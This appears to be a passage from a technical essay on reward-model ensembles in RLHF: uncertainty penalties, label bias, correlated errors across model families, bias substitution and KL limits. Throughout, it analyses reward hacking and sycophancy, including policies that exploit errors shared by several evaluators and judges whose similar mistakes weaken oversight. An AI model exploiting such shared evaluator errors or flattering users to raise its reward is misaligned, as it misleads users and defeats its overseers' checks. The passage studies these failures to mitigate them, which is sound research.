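which is about 5 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 50 for $\rho = 0.99$. With the higher correlation, 10,000 comparisons determine the weight of tone about as well as 200 comparisons in which tone varied independently. "Ample data" therefore has to mean ample data in which confident answers are sometimes wrong and hesitant ones sometimes right.

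Even when all three premises hold, a confident wrong answer can receive a penalty for another reason. For example, it might mention an obscure fact that the members score differently. But the obscure fact would then be the cause of the penalty, so a confident wrong answer about something familiar would not receive one.

### When tone only accompanies correctness

Suppose labelers reward only correctness, but nearly every confident answer in the data is correct and nearly every hedged one is wrong. The comparisons show that a confident correct answer is worth about 1 point more than a hedged wrong one. They contain little information about how to divide that point between correctness and tone, so ensemble members may divide it differently.

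Suppose five members give confidence 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 points, and give correctness the rest. The last three columns show the reward after subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance.

| Answer | Mean | Variance | λ = 0.5 | λ = 6.25 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, correct | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hedged, correct | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Confident, wrong | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
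| Hedged, wrong | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The members' disagreement about the confident wrong answer partly reveals this causal failure. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty only slightly lowers the reward for tone alone, and making a wrong answer sound confident still gains 0.46 points. The gain disappears at $\lambda = 6.25$, more than twelve times the weight that Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling.

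The penalty does not rank the hedged correct answer above the confident wrong one, because the two have the same mean and variance and so receive the same reward at every $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 6.25, the hedged correct answer also ranks below the hedged wrong one. The ensemble can be used to detect when an answer's tone doesn't match its correctness, but not to determine whether labelers were rewarding tone or correctness.

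A small number of exceptions in the data would make the members converge on the right weights, provided they can recognize a correct answer. In 100 comparisons between a confident wrong answer and a hedged correct one, labelers who care only about correctness would choose the correct one about 73 times. A member could then estimate the difference between the two weights with a standard error of about 0.23.

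That condition may be hard to meet, because tone is visible in any sentence, while correctness often takes knowledge to judge. If every member relies mainly on tone, their confidence weights might be 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The confident wrong answer then scores 0.90 on average, with a variance of only 0.005, and the hedged correct one averages 0.10. These scores look much like those of an ensemble whose labelers really reward confidence.

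Wang and colleagues built a dataset of this kind to study sycophancy. Each prompt included a user's tentative guess, which was correct. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. A reward model could fit these choices without using the phrase by identifying the correct response. If it couldn't do that, it would fit them best by giving the phrase a bonus of $\log 4$, or 1.39 points.

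They describe such misleading correlations as irreducible error, which more data or a larger model cannot remove. That is true of biased labels, but in this dataset, adding comparisons in which the user's guess was wrong would separate agreement from correctness, provided the labels still favoured the correct response.

The same problem occurs outside language models. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained reward models on preferences about simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the true reward depended only on the arm's distance from the target and the effort it used. The learned reward encouraged the arm to spin fast. This took it into states that the reward model had not seen in training, so the failure was extremal as well as causal.

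Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's joint angles, generally helped. It did not help in a task where a robot fed a person, because the main misleading correlation there involved the distance between the spoon and its target, which affects the true reward. A reward model can therefore give the wrong weight to a relevant feature, and removing that feature would not fix the error.

### Can a penalty favour the errors that members share?

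Penalizing errors that the members disagree about might lead the policy to rely more on errors they agree about. The calculations below are an inference from the KL-penalized objective, not an experimental result.

The ideal policy gives each response a probability of $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A penalty lowers the reward of disputed responses, so it lowers the sum to some smaller value $Z'$. Any response without a penalty then becomes more likely by the factor

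$$\frac{Z}{Z'} > 1.$$

This applies equally to good answers and to errors that all the members make. Suppose a policy starts with 90% ordinary answers and 5% each of two exploits. The members disagree about one exploit and agree about the other. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, optimization has these results:

| Kind of answer | Mean score | Variance | Share at the start | Share without the penalty | Share with the penalty |
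|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 90% | 14% | 24% |
| Disputed exploit | 2 | 4 | 5% | 43% | 1% |
| Agreed exploit | 2 | 0 | 5% | 43% | 74% |

The agreed exploit becomes more common, rising from 43% to 74% of answers, but the share of answers with either exploit falls from 86% to 76%. If the two exploits are equally harmful, the penalty helps. But if the disputed one lowers quality by 1 point and the agreed one by 3, the average quality loss grows from 1.7 to 2.2 points. More generally, removing a group of responses lowers average quality when that group was better on average than the responses that remain.

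The group may well contain good responses, because members can disagree about correctness more than about tone. Suppose all five members give 0.9 points for confidence, but give 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 points for correctness. A hedged correct answer has a mean score of 1.0 and a variance of 0.5, and a confident wrong answer scores 0.9 with no variance. The correct answer ranks first by mean score, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty reduces its reward to 0.75, below the wrong answer's 0.9.

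This example is more worrying than the table because the penalty itself gives the wrong answer the highest score. This could happen on difficult questions, where a confident tone is still easy to recognize but correctness is hard to judge.

Agreed errors increase in the table because the two exploits are alternatives, so suppressing one makes the other more common. This would not happen if a response could contain both features and they occurred independently in the starting policy's responses. The ideal policy would then adjust each feature separately, and penalizing rhyme would not change how often answers sound confident.

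But developers might respond to an uncertainty penalty by optimizing harder. Coste and colleagues' conservative ensembles, for example, needed a much weaker KL penalty than a single reward model did. Being able to optimize harder is an advantage when the labels are unbiased, but with biased labels it would let the policy move further towards whatever the labelers wrongly favour. A shared bonus of 0.24 multiplies the odds by 3.3 when the KL weight is 0.2, and by 11 when the weight is halved to 0.1.

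Averaging has a milder version of this effect in best-of-n sampling. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, the shared error a variance of 0.2, and each member-specific error a variance of 0.8, all normal and independent. Selecting the best of 100 responses with one reward model gives an average quality of 1.77 and an average shared error of 0.35. Selecting with the average score of five members raises these to 2.15 and 0.43. Both rise by 21% because averaging reduces the member-specific error, so selection depends more on quality and shared error.

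Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on the damage that such a search can do. If errors have no heavy tails, the winner's quality falls short of the best of $K$ responses by at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average, where $v$ is the error variance of the average score if the errors are normal. For $K = 100$, the limit is 6.1 with one member, 3.6 with five, and 2.7 with any number of members, because the shared variance of 0.2 remains. These limits are far above the actual shortfalls in the example. With five members, the winner's quality is only 0.36 below the average best. They do show that adding members cannot reduce the guaranteed limit to zero when the members share an error.

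Experimental evidence shows that policies can find errors that several evaluators share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to write solutions that other models would rate highly. Using a single evaluator led to reward hacking. Using several made the reward smoother during training, but accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems still rose and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. This confirms that shared errors can survive in an ensemble, but it doesn't show that an uncertainty penalty makes them more common. A direct test would train policies with and without the penalty at the same KL weight and compare how often each exploits a known shared bias.

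### Bias substitution

A related effect occurs when developers deliberately remove one bias from a reward model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that corrections such as a length penalty can redirect optimization towards other biases.

They describe each response by a list of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length and confidence. A feature is spurious if the average true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. To measure how much a reward model relies on each feature, they find the weights $g_i$ for which $\sum_i g_i\phi_i$ comes closest to the model's scores on a fixed set of responses, called the audit distribution. The basic correction then subtracts one feature's contribution:

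$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

On the audit distribution, this reduces the weight of feature $i$ to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. But users care about how the policy behaves after optimization, so Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original, and classify the result by two changes.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
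|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Their first theorem shows that no test on the audit distribution can tell apart successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true reward of every response. They construct four starting policies and keep the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the audit distribution the same for all four. Any audit therefore gives the same result for all four, but each optimized policy shows a different one of these outcomes.

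The second theorem is that measuring the true reward and the other features on the two optimized policies is enough to tell the categories apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the categories. In practice, developers can use the theorem to decide what to measure, but they still need a good measure of true reward and a list of the features that might change.

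A simple case shows how substitution can happen. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. If the original reward gives length a weight of $a$, removing it changes the optimized policy's average confidence by

$$-\frac{\rho a}{\beta}.$$

If shorter answers tend to be more confident, so that $\rho$ is negative, removing the credit for length makes the policy more confident. With $\rho = -0.5$ and $a = \beta = 1$, average confidence rises by half a standard deviation.

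The reward model's weight for confidence does not appear in this formula, so confidence would rise by the same amount even if that weight were zero. The effect the paper describes as redirected pressure can therefore be a side effect of how features occur together in the starting policy's responses, without the policy exploiting a second bias. The result may be just as bad for users, but correcting the reward model's weight for confidence would then address the wrong cause.

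Lamparth and colleagues tested length penalties of different strengths on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Between no penalty and the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The chance that a correct answer came with more stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change beyond the margin of error.

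Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the loss of accuracy. It is less clear that the rise in confidence explains this loss, because the rise was small and the loss was large. A model under pressure to be brief might also have left out reasoning that helped it answer. The experiment is strong evidence that correcting one bias can cause harm elsewhere, but weaker evidence about how that harm occurred.

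They also re-tested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. Across all responses, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest models now tended to score shorter answers higher. For three of those four, the new correlation was stronger than the original. In a survey of 30 published works on correcting biases, none reported enough measurements of other features to rule out substitution.

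An uncertainty penalty differs from these corrections because it targets no particular feature and acts only where the members disagree. But if it reduces the effective weight of a disputed feature by $a$, the same formula gives a rough estimate of its effect on an agreed bias. The estimate is rough because the penalty grows with the square of the feature. The agreed bias becomes stronger if the two features rarely occur together, as in the table of exploits, but weakens along with the disputed feature if they usually do. For example, penalizing disputed jargon might also make answers sound less confident.

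Correcting for a named feature can address a bias that all ensemble members share, which an uncertainty penalty cannot, but someone must identify the bias first. Some causal training methods do not require this step. They train the reward model to separate features that should affect the reward from those that should not, as in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026).

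### A causal failure or the wrong target?

If labelers reward a confident tone for its own sake, a reward model that adds 1.5 points for it represents the labels accurately, because changing the tone would change their choices. The mistake was to treat those choices as a measure of quality, so it may be clearer to say that the developer chose the wrong target.

Manheim and Garrabrant, however, define causal failure by the relationship between the metric and the goal. Label bias fits that definition because making an answer more confident raises the metric without advancing the goal. The definition applies whether the credit for tone came from the labelers or from the reward model's misreading of them. A failure can therefore be both causal, because of what happens when the policy changes the tone, and a result of label bias, because of where the credit for tone came from.

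The forum post *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness* treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about the causal diagram, which helps locate the error. When confidence merely accompanies correctness, the error is in the reward model, which represents tone as a cause of the labels. When labelers reward confidence, tone does affect the labels. The reward model represents this correctly, but the developer has overlooked it.

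"Wrong target" is the more useful description of label bias for choosing a remedy. The developer must then also decide what the right target is, because some of the credit for tone may be deserved. For instance, readers may value directness in an answer known to be correct, so removing all credit for it would overcorrect.

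## Making the members differ and checking them from outside

A defender of ensembles can accept the argument so far but blame the members, which all learned from the same labels, rather than the method. On this view, developers should build members that make different mistakes. If one reward model learned to give a confident tone higher scores and another didn't, they would score a confident wrong answer differently, and an uncertainty penalty could act on the difference.

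The reply is correct, because an error becomes visible once some members lack it, but members that lack the labelers' own biases are hard to find.

### Members from different model families

The simplest change is to build each reward model from a different company's language model. The members then differ in pretraining data and design, but language models from different families still make surprisingly similar mistakes.

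*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong answer. On a public leaderboard with 349 models, this happened 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another with 71 models, it happened 60% of the time, against 33%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

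Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Also, if the answer key is wrong, two models that were both right will appear to share an error. Still, common origins clearly matter. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities models assign to each answer. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend, because they account for a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

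Better models can have less shared error even as their disagreement becomes a worse indicator of it. Suppose each of five members has an error variance of 1, and the correlation between their errors is 0.4. The error variance of their average is 0.52, and the expected disagreement is 0.48. Now suppose a better generation of models has an error variance of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6. The error variance of the average falls by about a third, to 0.34, but disagreement falls by two thirds, to 0.16.

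### How many votes is a panel worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the earlier formula for the effective number of members, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli counted a departure from their majority as an error. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

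$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

independent ones. With 100 judges and the same correlation the figure would be 2.52, and it can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.56.

Nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Comparing a panel with its best member is somewhat unfair to the panel, because identifying that member requires already having correct answers. The average judge was right only 67.5% of the time, so voting helped someone who didn't know which judge to trust.

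Choosing one judge from each family did not help. The seven remaining judges were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, partly because Kohli kept the most accurate judge in each family, and these tended to fail on the same items. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different families. On RewardBench's pairs of responses, all nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

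Disagreement still helped predict errors. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those, compared with 37% of the items with any dissent. A developer who checked every disputed item would therefore find about 90% of the panel's errors, but would have to check 68% of the data.

The vote does no better on specialized material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

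These figures come from general language models casting votes, not reward models giving scores, so the exact numbers may not carry over. They are probably too optimistic about label bias, because Kohli counts the human majority as correct by definition, so a bias that most people share is not an error. Changing the model family can expose mistakes caused by pretraining or network design, but it doesn't affect the labelers' bias, because a Google model and a Mistral model trained on the same comparisons both learn to predict the same people's choices.

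Diversity inside a single network has the same limit. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) copies parts of a language model into eight "experts", trains them together on preference data so that they specialize, and then merges them into one ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning, versions with more active experts generally achieved higher gold scores than ensembles of four separate reward models. But the larger model that supplied the gold scores had learned from the same preference data, so if the labels favoured flattery, the gold scores would count it as an improvement.

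### Members trained by different people

An ensemble can expose the labelers' bias only if some of its members learn from labels without it. Suppose ordinary labelers add 1.5 points for a confident tone and 1 point for correctness, as in the earlier example. A second group, the fact-checkers, looks up the facts and is told to ignore tone, so it gives 1 point for correctness and nothing for confidence. Every member gives a hedged correct answer 1.0. The table shows what happens to a confident wrong answer as members trained on the fact-checkers' labels replace ordinary ones in an ensemble of five.

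| Members trained by fact-checkers | Mean | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one dissenting member, the minimum ranks the hedged correct answer first, and the variance penalty almost does. With two, even the plain mean ranks it first. The defense of ensembles therefore works here, but most of the benefit comes from better labels. A developer who knows that the fact-checkers are right about tone should use their labels for everything, as in the last row.

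The penalty is more useful when nobody knows which group is right. In the earlier case, half the labelers add 1 point for flattery and half subtract 0.5. A reward model trained on everyone's labels gives flattery a bonus of about 0.22. If each half trains its own member, the mean bonus is 0.25 and the variance is 0.56, so a penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers the bonus to −0.03.

This works only if the developer divides the labelers by a factor that matters for the bias. Random groups of 100 people have nearly the same average tastes. The variance between groups falls from 0.56 to about 0.006, and almost all of the bonus for flattery remains. Dividing labelers by profession, country or the instructions they received might be useful, but the developer has to guess in advance which of these matters for a given bias.

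Disagreement between groups also isn't always a sign of error. Experts may prefer a technical explanation that beginners find useless, and both may be right about what helps them. A penalty on disagreement would lower the reward for technical explanations and favour answers that no group minds.

Some evidence suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. However, Kohli draws the labels from pooled answers instead of following individual people, and measures people against their own majority. The estimate cannot detect a preference that nearly everyone has, and no choice of labelers would produce disagreement about it.

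### Adding the labelers' disagreement to the penalty

A developer can also measure disagreement between people directly, without training a separate reward model for each group. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores an action by

$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of an ensemble's value estimates, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of several annotators' ratings of the same action. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two sources, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength.

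The main tests use small grid worlds in which an agent walks towards a goal and can collect a reward from trap squares that the true objective penalizes. An ordinary agent visited traps about 16 times per evaluation. With discounting, the ensemble term alone reduced this to 4, the annotator term alone to 9, and both together to about 0. On a larger grid with three traps, visits fell by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. Elsewhere the paper reports 141 and 10 for what looks like the same test, so the relative reduction is more trustworthy than the counts.

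The annotators in these tests are simulated, and one of the three gives much noisier ratings on trap squares than elsewhere, so high annotator disagreement marks the traps by construction. If three real people all liked a trap equally, $\sigma_h$ would be 0 and the method would apply no discount for human disagreement. Singha acknowledges that the method preserves any systematic bias in the feedback. The remaining tests use simulated walking robots, and none involves a language model.

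Dividing by uncertainty would also need care with a reward model, because it can make bad responses look better by raising negative scores. If a response has an average score of −2 and the denominator is 2, its discounted score is −1. The zero of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, and about half of all scores are negative after centring. Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem.

For a language model, annotator variability would reveal responses that people disagree about, such as a joke that some find offensive, but not persuasive falsehoods that fool nearly everyone.

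### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested their analysis on public reward models. In one audit, four reward models from three families scored responses from two small language models, and a fifth reward model, from the Llama family, stood in for true quality. The four members were equivalent to 1.56 effective members on one language model's responses and 1.49 on the other's. Two members from the same family were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.2.

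A second audit used school mathematics problems from GSM8K, so an answer's true quality was whether it was correct. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each problem, and Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five reward models to choose one of them. The table converts each method's success rate on the 120 test problems into a count of correct answers.

| Rule for choosing an answer | Problems solved, out of 120 |
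|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, which models the members' common errors | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the members' error correlations | 13 |

The penalty beat the plain mean by one problem, and no rule was reliably better or worse than the mean. Using five reward models gave a success rate 2.8 percentage points higher than the average for single members, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

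The task makes it hard for any combination rule to stand out. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, and 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the mean gave a correct answer to 12 of those 44. The audit covers one task, one language model and five fairly old reward models, three from the same family. It is good evidence that clever combination rules don't fix this particular ensemble, but weak evidence about larger ones.

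### Why one anchor is not enough

The figure of about 1.5 effective members depends on the Llama reward model used as the ground truth. That model also makes mistakes, which can look exactly like errors the members share.

Write the anchor's measurement as $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is its own error. When a developer subtracts it from a member's score $q + c + u_j$, the result is

$$c + u_j - \eta.$$

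Every member's result contains the same $\eta$. If $\eta$ is independent of the members' errors and has variance $\tau^2$, the shared error appears to have variance $\operatorname{Var}(c) + \tau^2$. The disagreement does not change, because $\eta$ cancels when one member's score is subtracted from another's.

Suppose five members share no error, and both their errors and the anchor's have variance 1. Measured against the anchor, the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, so the ensemble appears to have 1.67 effective members instead of 5. In the first audit, an anchor with an error variance about 1.2 times that of a member could have produced the whole result by itself. In another of Kim and colleagues' tests, 20 language models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their departures from a human rating had a correlation of about 0.65, which would mean about 1.5 effective members,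 but some of that correlation may come from error in the human rating.

An anchor can also be wrong in the other direction. If it shares the members' bias toward a confident tone, then $\eta$ includes $c$, and subtracting the anchor hides the shared error. The ensemble would then seem more independent than it is, so 1.5 could be too low or too high.

Two anchors with independent errors solve the first problem. Let $\bar e$ be the error of the ensemble's average score. With one anchor, the developer can only compute the average of $(\bar e - \eta)^2$, which is $\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) + \tau^2$. With two, the developer multiplies the two measured errors together:

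$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar e - \eta_1)(\bar e - \eta_2)\big] = \operatorname{Var}(\bar e).$$

The anchors' errors average out because each is equally likely to be positive or negative, regardless of the other. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with a true variance of 0.625, the one-anchor estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626 as the anchors became noisier, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

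The method does not solve the second problem. If both anchors favor a confident tone as much as the members do, the shared error cancels from both factors, and the estimate again does not include it. The two anchors should therefore work in different ways. For example, one could be an exact check of the answer and the other a human expert.

Two reward models are a poor substitute for an exact check. Afrin and Shihab compared one from the Llama family with one from the Mistral family. The models' rankings of mathematics answers had a correlation of 0.42, but on open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so they tended to rank the same answers in opposite orders. At least one must have been a bad guide to quality, and nobody could tell which without an exact check.

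### A guarantee that needs 100,000 pairs

Afrin and Shihab also turn the two-anchor estimate into a certificate, an upper limit on how much quality a search can lose to scoring errors. They tried it on the mathematics problems, with the exact check and the Llama reward model as anchors.

The certificate first needs an upper limit on the error variance, which is the estimate plus a safety margin for chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, with $m$ pairs of responses and a 2.5% risk of being wrong, the margin is

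$$4\sqrt{\frac{\log 40}{2m}}.$$

With the 80 pairs available, the margin was 0.61. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, so the margin was about 36 times as large as the estimate. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and search size, the certificate's upper bound on the loss was 1, which holds for any score between 0 and 1. Reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

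Most of this work comes from requiring a guarantee that covers every kind of error. Testing for one suspected bias takes much less. A developer could write confident and hesitant versions of 100 correct answers and compare their scores. If the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 1 point across answers, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.1 points, which is small enough to detect a bonus of 0.24. However, someone has to suspect the bias before they can test for it.

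### Teaching the reward model to ignore a feature

The same pairs can train a reward model as well as test it. The developer changes one feature of an answer, such as its tone, while keeping the content fixed, and records the two versions as a tie. The Bradley–Terry loss counts a tie as half a win for each side, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Researchers call such pairs counterfactual because they show what the answer would have looked like if that feature had been different.

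How well this works depends on why the reward model gave credit for tone. If labelers rewarded only correctness and tone happened to accompany it, the ties don't conflict with any label. A member can fit all the data by giving correctness the full point and tone no credit, so even a modest number of ties can settle which of the two earned the reward, which the original comparisons left open.

If labelers reward tone itself, the ties reduce that bias but don't remove it, unless the developer also discards the biased comparisons or gives the ties much more weight. Suppose the original comparisons between answers that differ only in tone imply a bonus of 1.5 points for the confident answer, so that it wins 82% of the time. Adding an equal number of ties lowers its overall share to 66% and the best-fitting bonus to 0.66. With nine ties for every original comparison, the best-fitting bonus is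 0.13.

A tie is also correct only if tone does not affect quality. This is roughly true when the answer is known to be right. When the answer is a guess, the hesitant version is better because it warns the reader, and recording a tie would teach the reward model that the warning has no value. The developer could instead add pairs with the same tone in which one answer is right and the other wrong, so that the reward model has to learn to recognize correctness.

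Causal reward models build a similar requirement into training. Wang and colleagues, for example, penalize the reward model when its internal features carry information about a chosen attribute such as length. This avoids having to write new versions of each answer, but it can remove deserved credit. Suppose half of all answers are informative and worth 1 point more than the others, and 80% of the informative answers are long, compared with 20% of the others. Long answers are then 0.6 points better on average than short ones, and a score that is independent of length cannot reflect this real difference.

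Both methods correct every member at once, which an uncertainty penalty cannot do. Both can also shift optimization towards another bias, as length penalties sometimes do, so the developer still has to examine the optimized policy.

### Helping labelers check answers

Some label bias comes from labelers' preferences, and some comes from their inability to check answers. Better tools help with the second kind, which includes crowdworkers overlooking factual errors in assertive answers.

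In the earlier case, 55% of labelers choose a persuasive falsehood, so a majority vote is wrong even more often than a single labeler. If half of the mistaken labelers switch after seeing a source document, only 27.5% choose the wrong answer. The correct answer then leads by 0.97 points, and a majority of five is wrong only 13% of the time. With the document, adding labels makes the majority more accurate.

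A language model could check faster than a person with a document, but it may make the same errors as the model it checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A labeler who relies on such an assistant may become more confident in the errors that the reward models share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends using better individual models or grounding answers in sources rather than relying on consensus among models.

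Checking does not help when a labeler knows that an answer is flattering and likes it anyway. In that case, the developer has to change the labeler's instructions or decide that this preference should not count.

### What a KL penalty adds

A KL penalty limits how much more common any kind of response can become, including responses that every reward model overrates, so it can be used without knowing which errors exist.

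Suppose 5% of the starting policy's answers are flattering. If optimization moves the policy a KL divergence of 0.1 from its starting point, the share of flattering answers cannot rise above about 17%, however highly the reward models score them. At a divergence of 1 the limit is about 56%, and at 3 the share can reach 100%, because a policy that always flatters can have a divergence of only $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ from the starting policy.

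The penalty therefore has to be strong to contain a shared error, but a strong penalty also prevents real improvements, and a weak one may do little. Fu and Xue used a KL weight of 0.01, which had been enough for the conservative ensembles of Coste and colleagues. With a single reward model, the gold score still rose early in training, then collapsed. Their merged model's gold score also declined after its peak, but it ended well above the single model's.

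A KL penalty also doesn't help with flattery that the starting model already has. If a model sides with its users 90% of the time before preference training, the penalty works against reducing that rate, even when the reward model correctly scores honest answers higher.
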